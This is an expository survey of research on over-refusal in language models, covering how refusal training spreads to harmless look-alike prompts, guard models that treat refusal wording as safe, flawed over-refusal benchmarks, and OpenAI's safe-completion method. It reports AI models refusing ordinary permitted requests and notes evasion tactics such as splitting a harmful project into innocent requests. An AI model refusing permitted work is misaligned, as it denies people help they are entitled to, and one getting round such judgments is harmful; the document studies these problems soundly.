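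Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. As the models learned to refuse toxic prompts, they also increasingly refused harmless prompts that resembled the toxic ones, eventually over 20% of them. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even ordinary prompts, such as one about how hurricanes form.

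Their explanation is that training a model to refuse prompt x changes its response to another prompt x′ roughly in proportion to their similarity:

change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K measures how strongly a training update on one prompt affects the other. Toxic prompts and their harmless look-alikes had high similarity throughout training, so the model could not easily learn to refuse one without the other.

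The harmful examples contain many harmless features. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training prompt, and they call what remains a refusal trigger. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally to retrieve them. They then made these triggers progressively less like the original prompts and measured how often a Llama 3 model refused them. The "after" column comes from training that gave refusals of harmful prompts 20% of the weight and ordinary helpful answers 80%.

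| Test prompt | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless remainder | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Some details removed | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| General version | 2.0% | 45.4% |

The researchers also changed the helpful examples, replacing about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests matched to the triggers. Refusals of school math problems fell from 96% to 1%, and refusals of difficult but supposedly safe prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%. On one benchmark, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training data themselves. But a model that refuses almost every math problem has had unusually crude safety training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models.

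The replica degree request is almost entirely harmless, since it involves a prop, a document and a wish for realism. Labeling it "harmful" could therefore lead a model to refuse a wider range of harmless requests than labeling a burglary plan would. This is plausible, but these experiments did not test it because they used prompts chosen as harmful rather than contested ones.

Part of the spread may come from how models represent refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct patterns of internal activity for 11 kinds of refusal and related behavior. Strengthening any of these patterns made models refuse both harmful and benign prompts more often.

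Contested labels are only one possible cause of over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) investigates the structure of the refusals that models train on. Most refusals in the dataset it examined began with a refusal statement and then gave a reason. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that it is inaccurate to blame the training method itself for the refusals that made some 2023 models notorious. It also notes that modern chat services have separate filters, so a user may not know whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

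### Guard models that treat refusal wording as safe

Labels can also distort guard models. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited WildGuardMix, which contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

Most of these labels may well be correct, since a plain refusal seldom harms anyone. But a response can contain both refusal wording and harmful content, and a guard that rarely or never trains on that combination can learn to treat the wording as evidence of safety. When the researchers added refusal wording to harmful responses, guards trained on the two datasets often changed their classification to "unharmful". Adding unrelated sentences had much less effect. Guards trained on data derived from Aegis2, whose creators had added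 5,200 more varied safe responses, were far less susceptible. The guards differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the labels caused the weakness.

A guard with this bias could let needless refusals into a chatbot's training data. NVIDIA's recipe uses a moderation classifier to check that the preferred response to a safe prompt is safe. A needless refusal would pass that check, perhaps more easily than a careful answer on a sensitive subject. Unless another filter removed the refusal, the chatbot would learn to prefer it. This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which measured how often it happens.

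### Benchmarks of supposedly safe prompts

To measure over-refusal, researchers need prompts that a model clearly should answer. XSTest has 250 handwritten ones, and on average, only 17% of participants in the *ORFuzz* study considered a sampled prompt toxic. Larger benchmarks rely more on language models to decide what is safe.

For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, then kept the rewrites that a majority of three other models considered safe. They tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but rejected it as overly conservative, partly because it agreed less with the other models. The final panel therefore excluded a model that was likely to disagree with the others.

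The researchers calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were still toxic, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be toxic. They believe the true figure is lower. But 1.8% of the benchmark's 80,000 prompts is about 1,450, which is more than the roughly 1,000 prompts in its "hard" subset, chosen because at least three leading models refused them. Such models would be most likely to refuse the toxic prompts, so toxic prompts could make up a large part of the subset.

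Participants' judgments in *ORFuzz* support this suspicion. They classified about half of a sample from the hard subset as toxic, and on 32% of the prompts their toxicity ratings fell between 40% and 60%. The study had only 20 participants, with moderate agreement (kappa of 0.55), but clearly not everyone regards the prompts as safe.

Lyu and Rahmani used a 1,319-prompt version of this subset to measure "benign" refusals. The 5.1-point difference they found is about 67 prompts. Many people may want some of the additional refusals under the judge labels.

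*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used human annotators to select about 1,100 test prompts that seemed sensitive but were safe to answer "when sufficient context is provided". The model being tested doesn't receive that context, so many of these prompts may be unclear rather than known to be safe, and the paper calls some such prompts controversial. DeepSeek-R1's ordinary compliance rate was 87.5%, but it scored 99.7% when safe partial answers also counted as successes.

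Disagreement among annotators can even become a reason to rely less on people. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spoken requests, three annotators judged whether each request in a sample of 50 was benign, and they agreed exactly 84% of the time. The paper takes this as support for filtering prompts with a group of models, which it describes as more reliable and consistent, although consistent judges can still be wrong.

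Scores also depend on the choice of benchmark. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused substantially more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, so a developer can't generalize from either one alone. Other benchmarks contain mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that RM-Bench, a test for reward models, marks a refusal as the better response to a question about beating one's wife at checkers, so a reward model that sensibly preferred an answer would lose credit.

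### What counts as a refusal

Even when a prompt is safe, researchers have to decide whether the response is a refusal. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two annotators independently sorted 100 responses into full, partial or no compliance and agreed on every one. But for *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement on partial refusals was only 49%. For *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three of the researchers labeled 50 responses using a written definition, with a kappa of 0.70. A panel of models labeled five responses differently from the researchers' majority, and the researchers had split two to one on all five.

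Automatic detectors can overcount refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a program that searched for refusal phrases agreed with the human majority 80% of the time and found more refusals than people did. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) estimated that 36.5% of the nearly 219,000 responses its judge model labeled as refusals were probably not refusals. A similar detector in Lyu and Rahmani's study would make errors on both groups of models, so some of the errors should cancel out, unless one set of labels taught Gemma to word its refusals differently.

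The definition of a refusal can become part of the training. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), half the reward on harmless prompts comes from a judge model that checks for refusals. Its instructions describe refusals as direct statements such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". A model could pass this check with a vague answer, although the other half of the reward is for helpfulness and should discourage that.

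### The missing experiment

Experiments support each step from contested labels to over-refusal separately. Reward models strongly favor one response even in pairs that divided annotators, changing labels changes refusal rates, and training on harmful prompts makes models refuse the harmless text left when the harmful part is removed. But none of these studies follows a contested request from the annotators' votes to the finished chatbot's refusals. The claim that contested labels cause over-refusal therefore depends on combining results from different datasets, mostly on small models, and the size of the effect is unknown.

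A controlled experiment could test the whole path:

1. Collect several hundred requests with at least 50 human judgments each about whether a chatbot should answer. Write one answer and one refusal for every request.
2. Train copies of the same model on the same pairs, changing only the preferences for contested requests. One copy learns to refuse them all, one learns to answer them all, one follows the majority, and one learns from the votes in proportion.
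3. Train another copy with the contested requests replaced by an equal number that nearly everyone considers harmful, all paired with refusals.
4. Test every copy on new requests that vary in their similarity to the contested ones. Collect human judgments of these requests too, and have people read the complete responses.

*PluriHarms* (2026) could supply some of the material. It has 150 prompts chosen to provoke disagreement, and 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful those prompts were. Researchers would still have to ask whether a chatbot should answer them.

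The copy in the third step is needed because any training on refusals can make a model refuse more. If contested labels have an effect of their own, the copy trained to refuse contested requests should refuse more new requests that people consider safe than the copy trained to refuse clearly harmful requests. If both copies refuse equally often, the amount of refusal training is a more likely cause than the contested labels.

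## When the user's intent cannot be known

The annotators who split evenly over the replica degree had read the same message but disagreed about whether its sender would be making a prop or committing fraud. More annotators could not have settled the question, because the answer depended on the sender's intent, which none of them could know.

### Why intent resists classification

Many rules still depend on intent. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) quotes policies from Twitter, Meta, Instagram and TikTok that refer to what a poster meant. Wang and colleagues object that intent is a state of mind, not a feature of content. They also reviewed 42 datasets for training abuse detectors. Only 20 mentioned intent in the annotators' instructions, and only 15 gave annotators any context, such as the surrounding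 conversation. A detector trained on the other 22 learns what abusive posts look like, even if the company's policy depends on intent.

"Intent" needs defining, because courts distinguish acting to bring about a result from acting while knowing that the result is likely. A post's author and the many people who share it can also each have a different aim.

A chatbot often has only one message from which to judge a user's intent. Someone defending a computer system and someone attacking it may send the same message, such as a question about how a piece of malware survives a restart. Other users have no settled intent for a classifier to detect. For example, a user who is furious with a former colleague may not have decided what to do with that person's home address.

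Asking users to state their purpose is of limited help, because anyone can make one up. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 requests from a student competition in which every requester was defending a system. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention by rewording requests, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest the models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers.

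That suspicion can be statistically sound even if most people who make the claim are honest. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question and 100 of them mean harm. If half of those 100 claim to be professionals, and a tenth of the other 9,900 truthfully do, then 50 dishonest people and 990 honest ones make the claim. About 4.8% of the people making the claim mean harm, compared with 1% of everyone who asks, but a model that refused them all would turn away 990 honest people to stop 50. A model told to assume good intent, as xAI told Grok, would answer all 1,040.

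### One message from 10,000 people

A system that has only the text of a message must give the same verdict to everyone who sends it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Its example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most senders are probably curious or careful, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should normally explain which chemicals not to mix. A request for detailed instructions for making the gas deserves more hesitation.

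Suppose again that 100 of the 10,000 senders mean harm. A classifier that labels the message "benign" is correct for 99% of the senders, but that doesn't determine how to respond. Suppose also that a full answer is worth one unit to each of the other 9,900 senders, while a limited answer is worth 0.6 units to each of them and adds only 1% as much harm. The table shows the total benefit minus the total harm for three questions that differ in how much harm a full answer would add.

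| Harm a full answer adds, per harmful sender | Full answer | Limited answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 9,800 | 5,939 | 0 |
| 500 units | −40,100 | 5,440 | 0 |
| 100,000 units | −9,990,100 | −94,060 | 0 |

The share of harmful senders is 1% in every row, but the best response changes from a full answer to a limited one to a refusal. It depends on how much the answer adds to what those 100 people could do anyway. Dangerous instructions that are already on the first page of a web search add little. Anthropic applies this argument to extreme cases. It says some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the harm they could do is low.

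The numbers in the table are invented, and a real developer would have to estimate them. The 1% would also change, because once people learn that a certain phrasing gets an answer, those who mean harm have a reason to copy it.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to computer security. Experts rated requests while ignoring the stated purpose. Scanning a private program for weaknesses contributes little to an attack, and writing code to exploit those weaknesses contributes much more. Writing the code, finding targets and running it against them is nearly the whole attack. In one of the paper's examples, two requests for identical actions had different opening sentences, and three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

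One of the framework's five ratings still involves intent. It estimates how often legitimate users would make the request, on the reasoning that an unusual request is more likely to come from an attacker. This estimate covers senders as a group and doesn't depend on what any one of them claims.

### A character's intent and the user's

In the scene where a chemist plans a poisoning, the chemist's intent to kill is almost no evidence about the user who requested the scene, since most people who write about murderers are harmless. If another story ends with a woman buying weedkiller after a quarrel and doesn't reveal why, her intent is indeterminate, like the age of the person at the station.

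A chatbot deciding whether to write a fictional scene should consider whether the finished passage would work as instructions outside the story. This is a better test than the characters' intent, which doesn't settle the question. A poisoning scene, for example, can fill readers with dread without telling them the dose. Anthropic recognizes both that serious fiction explores crime and abuse and that some people use fiction to disguise harmful requests. Judging the passage handles most of both problems, though a novelist who wants the chemistry to be right will lose some accuracy.

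An annotation form for fiction requests should include separate questions about what the character intends, whether the user has stated an intention to harm anyone outside the story, and whether the text would help someone do so. The user can specify the character's intent as part of the story, annotators can check what the user wrote for a stated intention to harm, and the last question is about the output.

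### Safe-completion training

In August 2025 OpenAI described a training method based on this shift from the request to the output. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with two requests for the same electrical details for igniting pyrotechnic material at a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. In a shorter account with the same title, OpenAI notes that a person asking about igniting fireworks could be planning a July 4th display, working on a school project or building explosives.

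OpenAI first changed the policy's test from whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would amount to "meaningful facilitation". A response meets that description if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with a working procedure.

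Training then has two stages. The supervised stage teaches the basic behavior:

1. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the policy for its category, such as privacy or illicit behavior. Its instructions are to choose one of three responses: a direct answer if the request is harmless, a safe completion if the policy restricts the content without banning it, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.
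2. A judge model that can read the policy discards unsafe answers.
3. The new model trains on the original prompts without the policy text, using the recorded reasoning and answers as its targets. It therefore has to learn to recall the policy and apply it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and training favors those with higher rewards. One reward model scores safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. Another scores helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is

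r = h × s.

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives.

| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview within the policy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
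| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model gets the highest reward for giving the overview, and it doesn't have to decide whether this user is a technician or a bomber. A bare refusal gets almost no reward, which should discourage needless refusals. But the formula does not rule out violations. If the safety model scored the borderline answer at 0.8, that answer's reward would be 0.72, higher than the overview's. The method therefore depends on the safety model giving mild violations low enough scores.

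Intent still plays a small role. If a user clearly says they want to cause harm, the policy requires the model to refuse, even when the information is general enough to give to anyone else. OpenAI (2025) also added the approach to its Model Spec that October. The Spec lets models depart from instructions in categories that require "refusal or safe completion".

### OpenAI's comparisons

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in the type of safety training they received. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Human reviewers compared each pair's answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

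| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| Production pair: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| Production pair: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

A larger test used about 9,000 prompts and a judge model. It separated out "dual-use" prompts, whose intent was unclear. On those, GPT-5 Thinking's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. The controlled pair also showed a safety gain on dual-use prompts, along with a small gain in helpfulness. The controlled pair is better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 might have improved on o3 under any safety training.

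Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the judge rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was about equal, but helpfulness rose by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

The largest gain in helpfulness in the controlled pair, more than a full point, came on malicious prompts. It is less impressive than it looks, because a bare refusal scores 1 on this scale and a refusal that teaches the user about safety scores 2, so a model can gain a point by refusing more informatively. The averages also don't show a drawback in the fireworks example. GPT-5 withheld the electrical figures and suggested consulting safety standards and the manufacturer's data, so a licensed technician would have got more from o3.

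The researchers used intent labels again in the evaluation because they needed them to report results for dual-use prompts. They concede that intent is "relatively subjective" and that their classifier sometimes labeled arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

### Matched requests with different aims

An average over unrelated prompts can't show whether a model responds to intent or to some other difference, since malicious prompts may also be more technical. To control for this, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 115 sets of matched prompts. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, written to be equally specific and complex, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four computer science students validated the results.

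The main safety measure counts a task as safe only when a model responds safely to all three versions of it. Suppose a model responds safely to 80% of the prompts of each version. It scores 80% if its failures all occur on the same tasks, but only 40% if no two occur on the same task. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 responded safely to all three versions of more tasks.

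The most awkward finding for safe completion concerns general answers, the method's usual compromise. The judge model sorted 20 models' responses to dual-use prompts by the kind of help each response gave.

| Type of response | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General discussion of the requested topic | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

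An answer that gives no procedures can still reveal which weakness to exploit. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that models should turn an ambiguous request into a safer task and help properly with that. The figures don't prove that this change alone would cut unsafe answers by two-thirds, because models may choose general discussion for the most dangerous prompts and offer safer tasks mainly when those are easy to find. A fair test would have one model answer the same prompts in each style.

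Paraphrasing also changed the outcome. On average, the responses to a dual-use prompt and its paraphrases were all safe in 53% of sets, all unsafe in 21% and mixed in 25%. Some of the mixing is probably noise, because the researchers ran most models at default settings, which usually allow random variation. The 25% figure does not include a noise correction like the one Weng and colleagues made.

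When a model gave an unsafe answer, the researchers showed it the prompt again and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a restricted answer or a refusal, even though its first answer had been unsafe. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared vague and specific wordings of the same harmful aim, keeping only pairs in which the model could correctly state the aim of both. The refusal rate was still 17.5 percentage points lower for the specific wording. A model can therefore identify the intent behind a message and still respond to it inconsistently.

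OpenSafeIntent does not isolate the effect of safe-completion training, because its 20 models come from several companies and no two differ only in training method. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, at 0.56 out of 1 against an average of 0.42.

The benchmark expects full help with the benign version of a request and restricted help with the others, but a malicious user can write the benign version instead. The model can safely treat two versions differently if they call for different information, as when one asks how to detect an attack and the other how to carry it out. If they call for the same information, the benchmark rewards the model for believing what the user claims.

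### Severity and usefulness are contested too

Judging the output replaces intent, which nobody can observe, with two attributes that people dispute. The students who checked OpenSafeIntent's judge model rated the severity of harm in 120 responses from 0 to 3. They disagreed most on dual-use prompts, where intent was unclear. On these prompts, each student's rating differed from the mean of the other three by an average of 0.56 points, about twice as much as on benign or malicious prompts. The judge model rated dual-use responses 0.71 points less severe than the students did, so the study's unsafe rates may be too low by the students' standards.

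Rewarding a model for helpfulness still requires an assumption about the user's goals. An overview of how locks work is useful to a curious student but nearly worthless to a locksmith. A wrong assumption about these goals usually makes the answer less useful, while a wrong guess about malice can lead to giving out dangerous instructions or refusing altogether.

Judging the answer is still better than judging an anonymous sender's motives, which reviewers have no comparable way to check. If two reviewers disagree about an answer, they can read the same words, test whether the procedure works and check how easily someone could find it elsewhere. They can then write the result into the policy as a precedent.

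### Decisions that still need evidence of intent

A stated wish to cause harm deserves more weight than a stated good purpose, because people who mean no harm have little reason to say they do. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill a sister. Whittling instructions are safe to give to nearly everyone, but people who state that purpose are a different group from those who ask about whittling in general. Some of them are joking, and refusing them does little harm.

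Judging one output at a time also fails when a user divides a harmful project into small, innocent-looking requests. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for controls that cover multiple prompts. Suppose 1% of users mean harm, and they are twice as likely as other users to send each of ten requests. If the requests were independent evidence, together they would multiply the odds of harmful intent by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise its probability from 1% to about 91%. But such requests are seldom independent. A security consultant auditing one system might send all ten, so the tenth adds almost no evidence to the first.

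Closing an account or reporting someone to the police also requires a judgment about the person, and assessing a single answer is not enough to make it. Repeated behavior is better evidence, and Wang and colleagues suggest that users who repeatedly post abuse may be acting more intentionally, but their intent still has to be inferred. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), which proposes a way to moderate social networks of AI agents, treats each possible intent as a hypothesis to test against behavior. A company investigating an account should do the same, by comparing the whole sequence of requests with what a legitimate project would produce and letting the user explain it before imposing a penalty.
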